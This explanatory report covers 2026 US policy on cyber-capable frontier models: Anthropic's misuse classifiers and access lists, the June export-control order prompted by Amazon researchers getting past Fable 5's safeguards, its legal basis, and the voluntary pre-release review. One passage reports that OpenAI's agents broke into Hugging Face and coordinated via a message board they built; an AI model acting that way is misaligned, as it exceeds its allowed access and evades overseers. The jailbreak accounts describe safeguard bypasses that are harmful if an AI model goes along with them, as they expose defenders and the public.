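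When attackers are rare, a wider safety margin mostly blocks honest users. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 security requests come from attackers. A classifier that blocks 90 percent of those and 5 percent of harmless requests stops 90 attackers' requests and 4,995 harmless ones. If a wider margin raises those rates to 99 percent and 15 percent, the classifier stops nine more attackers' requests and 9,990 more harmless ones. Anthropic might still accept that trade, since a single exploit against a widely used library can do far more harm than thousands of refusals.

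After Amazon researchers got past Anthropic's classifiers, which led to the US export-control order of June, the company trained a new classifier within weeks. It blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Defenders had the same trouble with other companies' models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured the effect with a set of requests for advanced security work, such as developing exploits and bypassing logins. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many the models completed:

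| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests, but doing so made almost no difference on this test because GPT-5.6 Sol was itself trained to refuse such requests. A defender who needs an exploit to confirm a flaw therefore needs a differently trained model as well as an exemption from the safeguards. The test covers only the riskiest kinds of work, so it gives little evidence of how often the public model refuses ordinary defensive tasks.

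Anthropic has tried to reduce the downside of restricting access by sharing the model's results without giving users direct access to the model. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security to scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. The method works best for private code, because anyone can have a copy of an open-source library, and a list of its unpatched flaws would help an attacker even without an exploit.

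### Leaks and the dispute over a longer list

The first access list failed to keep out a small group in a private online forum, who got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. How they did it was still unclear when the article appeared.

Later in April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to expand the list from about 50 organisations to about 120. An unnamed official said that more users meant more chances of misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was already a user, so the government was partly protecting its own service as a customer. That is a weaker reason than the risk of misuse for keeping a hospital supplier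 off the list. Anthropic declined to comment, and was considering raising money partly to pay for more computing capacity. In June it expanded the list to about 200 organisations, after what it described as close collaboration with the US government and others.

A simple calculation shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose each partner has the same small chance *p* of a leak in any month, and that leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* partners over *m* months is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *m*). With a monthly chance of 0.1 percent, six months give about 26 percent for 50 partners and 51 percent for 120. The table adds other assumptions:

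| Partners | Leak within six months if *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 120 | 30% | 51% | 76% |
| 200 | 45% | 70% | 91% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that security at each partner matters as much as the number of partners. Sharing access with 120 partners would be as safe as sharing it with 50 if better security cut each partner's monthly chance of a leak from 0.1 to about 0.04 percent. With OpenAI's 2,000 organisations, the same 0.1 percent would make a leak practically certain, so anyone running a programme of that size has to assume that unauthorised people will gain access to some accounts.

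The harm from a leak depends on what is stolen. Glasswing partners use the model through Anthropic's service or a cloud company's, and do not hold its trained parameters. A thief who steals a partner's login can misuse the model only until someone notices and closes the account, but could keep a copy of the parameters for good. This makes monitoring at least as important as keeping the list of partners short. Anthropic now generally requires members of its verification programme to let it retain records of their use. The calculation also omits the benefits of a longer list, since each new partner may repair software that others depend on.

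Vetting users does not prevent a model from causing harm that no user intended. In the summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Axios reported that the agents had set up a message board to share the vulnerabilities they found. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. It now advises Daybreak members to run such models in isolated environments and review their actions, since even a trustworthy user may not control everything the model does.

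### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had said that a filter must be both strong and precise, and that it knew of no developer that had achieved this for a model like Mythos. Fable 5's wide margin made its filter stronger but less precise.

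The pause applies to general release. In October Anthropic had told members of its verification programme that they would get new models as they came out, so the pause mainly affects people outside the programme. Developers of open-weight models can keep publishing theirs during the pause.

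## What happened when the US government ordered two models withdrawn?

Anthropic had been selling Claude Fable 5 to the public for three days when, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreigners from using it and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The department lifted the order 18 days after issuing it, before any court had ruled on it.

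### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon warned administration officials about the model, giving them a report that described its researchers getting past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing power and was one of Glasswing's launch partners. Amazon's spokesperson would not discuss the conversations, and said only that governments often ask the company about security risks.

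Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

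Lutnick told Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the US. The order therefore covered, for example, a German engineer on a work visa in California, as well as many of Anthropic's own staff.

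The order was formally a licence requirement, not a ban, and Americans could have kept using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many people also use its models through other companies' products, and those companies would have had to sort their users by nationality too. Anthropic left its other models running.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser and now co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, gave the government's side the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order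 "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the bypass. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts Sacks's further argument that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way of operating that weapon minor.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that Friday, described a much smaller problem. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis of the order, and found that the researchers had used the technique to identify a few simple flaws that were already known. Anthropic later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

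Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's findings are right, the results Amazon reported gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models, including one from a Chinese company that the order did not bind.

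These tests are good evidence of what the researchers got out of the model but weaker evidence of what someone else might have, because a technique that reveals easy flaws might reveal hard ones too. Anthropic responds that the requests fell inside its classifiers' safety margin and that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help ordinary defenders need, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

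The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view of how dangerous the reported results were. Its decision to keep the model online is harder to judge. Anthropic was assessing a hole in the safeguards of a product it had launched three days earlier, and the two sides had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access. But training a classifier takes longer than 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon Anthropic only had time to pause access.

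Jeffrey Kessler defended the order before a House committee in July. He runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these export controls within the Commerce Department. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre. Anthropic has described one CAISI finding, in which the centre's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That finding does little to show there was an emergency, but Anthropic chose to publish it, and the government has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned.

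People also suspected other motives. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Others saw the order as retaliation. Anthropic had spent months in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection. The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's own measures against the company, and neither ruling explains why Commerce acted in June. A federal judge found the measures unlawful in August, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reported that a divided appeals panel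 ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Claude from its supply chain.

An administration official gave Axios a simpler reason for singling out Anthropic: no other company's model passed the bar that Mythos had set. Independent benchmarks from the spring partly support this, since Mythos Preview was far ahead of its rivals at writing exploits. But those rivals could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

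### How the order ended

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. Its technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026), Amodei stayed out of the talks, which reduced friction.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A third letter, on 30 June, removed the requirement for both models, according to GigaLaw's *Commerce Department Lifts Restrictions on Anthropic's AI Models*.

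| Letter | Who needed a licence | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Every foreign person | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Foreign persons outside the exempted groups | Back for selected US organisations | Still off |
| 30 June | Nobody | Wider access under discussion | Back worldwide from 1 July |

Mythos 5 came back first, although it was the less protected model. That makes sense if the concern was who used the models, because Mythos 5 went to a short list of vetted organisations. It also shows that the original order fitted the problem poorly. The bypass mattered because it might give Fable 5's users the abilities of Mythos 5. The American companies on the Mythos 5 list already had those abilities with the government's knowledge, so cutting them off did nothing to prevent the bypass in Fable 5.

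The government continued to influence the access list after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on when its other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would regain access to Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the executive order President Trump had signed four weeks earlier made government review voluntary.

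Besides training the new classifier to block Amazon's technique, Anthropic published four commitments on the day the controls ended:

- Early access: the government can test models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic will assign technical staff to help.
- Warnings: Anthropic will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication. It will also join a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities.
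- Resources: it will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- A common standard: it will work with officials and rival companies towards voluntary security and testing standards for all leading developers.

Anthropic described its list of commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Wingrove and Metz reported after the second letter that it was unclear what the company had done to satisfy the government, so nobody outside the talks can tell which commitments it made in exchange for lifting the order. Anthropic published the commitments in a blog post, with no stated penalty for breaking them. It also said that such rules should become binding regulation and apply equally to every leading developer.

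### The "is informed" letter

The Commerce Department controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Normally the department publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check it to see whether they need a licence.

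An "is informed" letter is a quicker route. BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, and the requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) finds nothing new in the method but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. The speed is an advantage, because a rule that took six months to write would have been useless if a bypass had put a working cyberweapon in the hands of strangers.

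Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users or serve their purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to cover every foreign person in every country. The government could reply that spies would hide their location when signing up, but it would still have to explain why a hospital in Canada posed the same risk.

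The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether his department had first consulted other agencies and given public notice, as a later part of the same section requires. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for ending the restriction, and asked whether unrestricted models had similar capabilities. Kessler confirmed in July that there had been no interagency review and maintained that the law did not require one.

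### Is using a model an export?

Export licence requirements apply only to exports, such as sending an item out of the country. The regulations also cover "deemed exports", which occur when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Legally, that counts as an export to the person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives a controlled chip design to a French colleague in the same office has exported it to France.

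A Fable 5 user sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer back. The model's weights (its trained parameters) stay on the server, and the user does not see its source code. The legal dispute is largely about whether Anthropic "releases" technology to the user in this exchange.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority plausible. He separated three things the order might control: the models' weights, their dangerous answers, and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the bypass. Dangerous answers might also be covered, because working attack code could be "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled hacking tool. Access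 to the running model was the hardest to justify, and he thought it far from clear that remote use is an export at all. To defend a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It relies on a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Companies still rely on advisory opinions about cloud computing that BIS issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically not treated foreigners' use of software on an American server as an export, as long as they cannot download the software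 and do not receive its code or any controlled technology.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model's abilities, access begins to look like a transfer. The Harvard essay responds by comparing the model's answers to object code, the translated version of source code that computers run. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from object code, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. The essay argues that the chance of distillation should therefore not make a chat with Fable 5 count as a release either.

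Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay reach different conclusions, but both doubt that remote use alone is an export. They differ mainly over the model's answers, but Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter named the two models but no category of answers, and it did not identify which controlled items the models' answers would help anyone build. The sceptics have the better case on the order as Lutnick wrote it. An order limited to working exploit code would have been easier to defend and would not have affected most of Fable 5's users.

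Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. The Harvard essay calls this a plausible way out because Fable 5 was so widely available. But Anthropic had published a service, not the model behind it, and had never offered Mythos 5 to the public. The exception would fit an open-weight model much better, which is awkward because a developer could then escape the control by giving the model away completely.

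Sanctions law would not have solved the government's problem. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies to more kinds of dealings than export law, and American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The Treasury office that runs sanctions also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. It would be even harder to apply an existing emergency order on communications technology to exports to allies, because the order was designed for imports from foreign adversaries.

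### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to set the order aside, The Next Web (2026) reported, and argued among other things that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the order a week later. Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* once access was back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. The judge never decided whether the order was lawful, so BIS could send the same letter to another developer, and the question would have to be argued again from the beginning.

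Congress could settle part of the matter by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. Its sponsors aimed it at Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. The House passed the bill on 12 January by 369 votes to 22. The Senate referred it to its banking committee and has not passed it, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

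Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today, since Congress would otherwise have no reason to grant it. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubt. The bill would make it much easier to require a licence for remote use of a model, but it would not specify which models count as controlled items or what evidence the government needs before it cuts off every foreigner at once.

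In November BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud services without overturning it. Because the rule applies to chip exports, it does not settle whether chatting with a model on an American server is an export.

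### What the shutdown cost

Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, and businesses that had built it into their products had to find every call to it in their systems and switch to another model. For the first two weeks, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from accessing the two models without a licence, while the company was trying to repair one model's safeguards.

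Defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks in the United States and for longer abroad. The loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The earlier illustration, in which defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, gives a rough upper limit on the effect of a two-week loss. If all repairs had stopped for 14 days, the number of unfixed flaws at any later date would be about 18% higher (2^(14/60) ≈ 1.18). The true effect was surely smaller, because open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle and could keep working through them. Companies that were using Mythos 5 to search their own code lost more than these maintainers did.

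The shutdown did some permanent harm. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* predicts that the new classifier will make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive work. Anthropic did close a known gap and promise the government earlier access to its models, but it could probably have done both with Fable 5 still online. The shutdown was justified only if the bypass was dangerous enough that a few more weeks of exposure mattered, and the evidence published since suggests that it was not.

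One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not cross the White House again. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" and pointed out that the same bureau was letting advanced chips go to China. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could get the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they skipped the voluntary review.

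## How does the US government review models before release?

President Trump created a voluntary way for developers to show new models to the government when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. The order outlines the review and leaves the details to a framework, which the White House finished in August but had not published by mid-October. Much of the public evidence about how a review works comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which officials asked the company to hold back in June, before the framework existed.

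### What the order sets up

The review applies to "covered frontier models". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as printed in the Federal Register, defines these by their cyber capabilities alone. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

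If the tests were public, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But while the threshold is secret, a developer can't tell whether its next model will cross it without asking the government.

A developer that chooses to take part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model.
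2. If so, it gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. It works with the government to select the trusted partners who will get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the total delay before public release can be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

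The order has no procedure for a model that does badly in the review. It does not give officials the power to refuse a release, require particular safeguards or withdraw a model later. On paper, the government learns about the model early and helps choose its first users, and the developer makes the other decisions about its release.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on reviews authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export-control law against Anthropic ten days later without breaching the clause. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for ignoring it.

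### Help for defenders

The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for the flaws that models find, within 30 days and in collaboration with the NSA, CISA and companies that volunteer. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop several teams from scanning the same code, confirm that reported vulnerabilities are real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute the patches.

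Duplicate and false reports waste maintainers' time, so this could help. But open-source software mainly lacks people to write repairs, and the order provides no new money for that work. It asks the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to people developing AI tools for *detecting* vulnerabilities, which would probably add to the backlog of reports awaiting repair.

The order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Few of these organisations could have lobbied Anthropic for a place in Project Glasswing. If CISA does this well, it could correct this weakness in developers' access lists.

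### From 90 days to 30

Trump nearly signed a different order in May. Under a draft described in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 20 May, developers would have been asked to share models with the government at least 90 days before public release and to give some operators of critical infrastructure access too. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, and the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), both reported "up to" 90 days, a maximum rather than a minimum. BGR added that some industry officials wanted 14 days.

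Trump pulled the draft hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. The final version shortened the review and added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies must consult.

The length matters because a review uses up part of the time before open-weight models catch up. The earlier illustration can show how much. Suppose again that defenders know of 1,000 flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every 60 days, but cannot start until the review ends. The table shows how many flaws are left when an open-weight model arrives, using AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months:

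| Length of review | Unfixed if open models take 4 months | Unfixed if they take 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 88 |
| 14 days | 294 | 104 |
| 30 days | 354 | 125 |
| 90 days | 707 | 250 |

A 30-day review leaves about 41 percent more flaws than no review, and a 90-day review leaves almost three times as many as no review. The increase would be smaller if the government reported flaws to maintainers during the review, or if the developer would have needed some of the time for its own tests anyway. The benefit of a review could also outweigh the harm from the delay if reviewers find a weak safeguard before attackers do.

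### GPT-5.6 as the test case

In late June, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

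OpenAI's own tests partly supported the concern. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for Chrome's V8 engine, while producing about a third as much text. In other tests on Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" level in its internal safety rules. The government was still preparing its classified threshold, so it and OpenAI had no common standard for deciding whether the model was too dangerous to release.

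The limits also applied to the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, which was already public, so holding Terra back for two weeks probably improved security much less than holding back Sol.

The preview began on 26 June with 20 partners, who could use the models through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Quartz (2026) and The Stack. Accounts of who chose them differ in an important way:

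- Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".
- OpenAI's public announcement was milder, and said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government.
- OpenAI also described a process in which it sends names and the government gives feedback, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported.

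None of these accounts establishes whether OpenAI could have admitted a customer over officials' objections. If it could not, the officials were approving customers rather than just giving advice.

OpenAI went along with the request, but Altman wrote in the memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". The announcement said such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from those who need them, including cyber defenders. The company accepted the limits because it saw them as the best route to a wide release within weeks. It also gave its own safety reason for a phased release, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. But Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the government's request changed the plan.

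CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then tested the models, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not name any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the delay made the release safer. Altman thought the testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and he expected the next review to go more smoothly.

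A White House official denied that the government had cleared any model for release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in a statement reported in Axios' *Scoop*, adding that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework by its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, and many observers had therefore expected to read it. An official said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

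Companies went through the document with officials at the White House the next day. Those present included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. What outsiders know of the terms comes mainly from people briefed on these meetings, as reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August:

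- Scope: the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models: nothing in the framework restricts them once their developers have released them.
- Security: during the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.
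- Reviewers: officials from various parts of the government take part, and no single agency runs the review.
- Timing: officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, not early versions.

The definition is wider than the one in the order, which mentions only cyber capabilities. "National security risk" could also include biological weapons. Officials might still apply it only to hacking, but the reported wording would allow them to cover other risks.

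Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the limits on employees to mean the company's own staff. If that is right, the review would affect how a company uses a model internally as well as when it sells it. Internal use can be dangerous. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model when its agents began coordinating in ways that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. But strict limits could keep engineers from fixing the problems that the government's testers find. Submitting a nearly finished model lets the government test what the public will use, but a serious fault found at that stage is harder to fix without delaying the launch.

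The trusted partners remain unknown. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they could include foreign governments. This matters to allies whose networks run the same software as American ones.

No public list shows which companies have joined. Nolan reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements. Both reports can be true if the companies agreed informally. The text may not have been final either. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

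The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with the White House in September, appears to be a separate agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary and lists board oversight among its subjects. A company's signature on this accord is therefore not evidence that it submits its models for the 30-day review.

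Calls to publish the framework continued into the autumn. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its release, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wrote *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Officials also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

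### Releases since August

Several models released after August, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, went to trusted partners first and other customers later, as the order sets out. This is weak evidence that the framework shaped the releases, because Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, two months before the order, and developers have their own reasons to start with vetted users. The order does not require the government or the developer to announce that a review has taken place, what it found or how long it lasted, so customers may not know whether a developer went through the review or skipped it.

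In October, Anthropic and the US government were jointly reviewing each application to the top tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. This resembles the joint selection of trusted partners described in the order, although Anthropic had already promised closer cooperation when the export controls ended in June.

### Why open models are outside the review

A review before release does little about a model whose developer does not want to cooperate. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. He expects the government to handle those models through separate rules on access and procurement. The American review could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

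The exclusion also affects American companies that publish their models, though it is unclear whether it helps or hurts them. They avoid a possible delay of a month or more, but customers may prefer closed models if they believe the government has approved them. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost".

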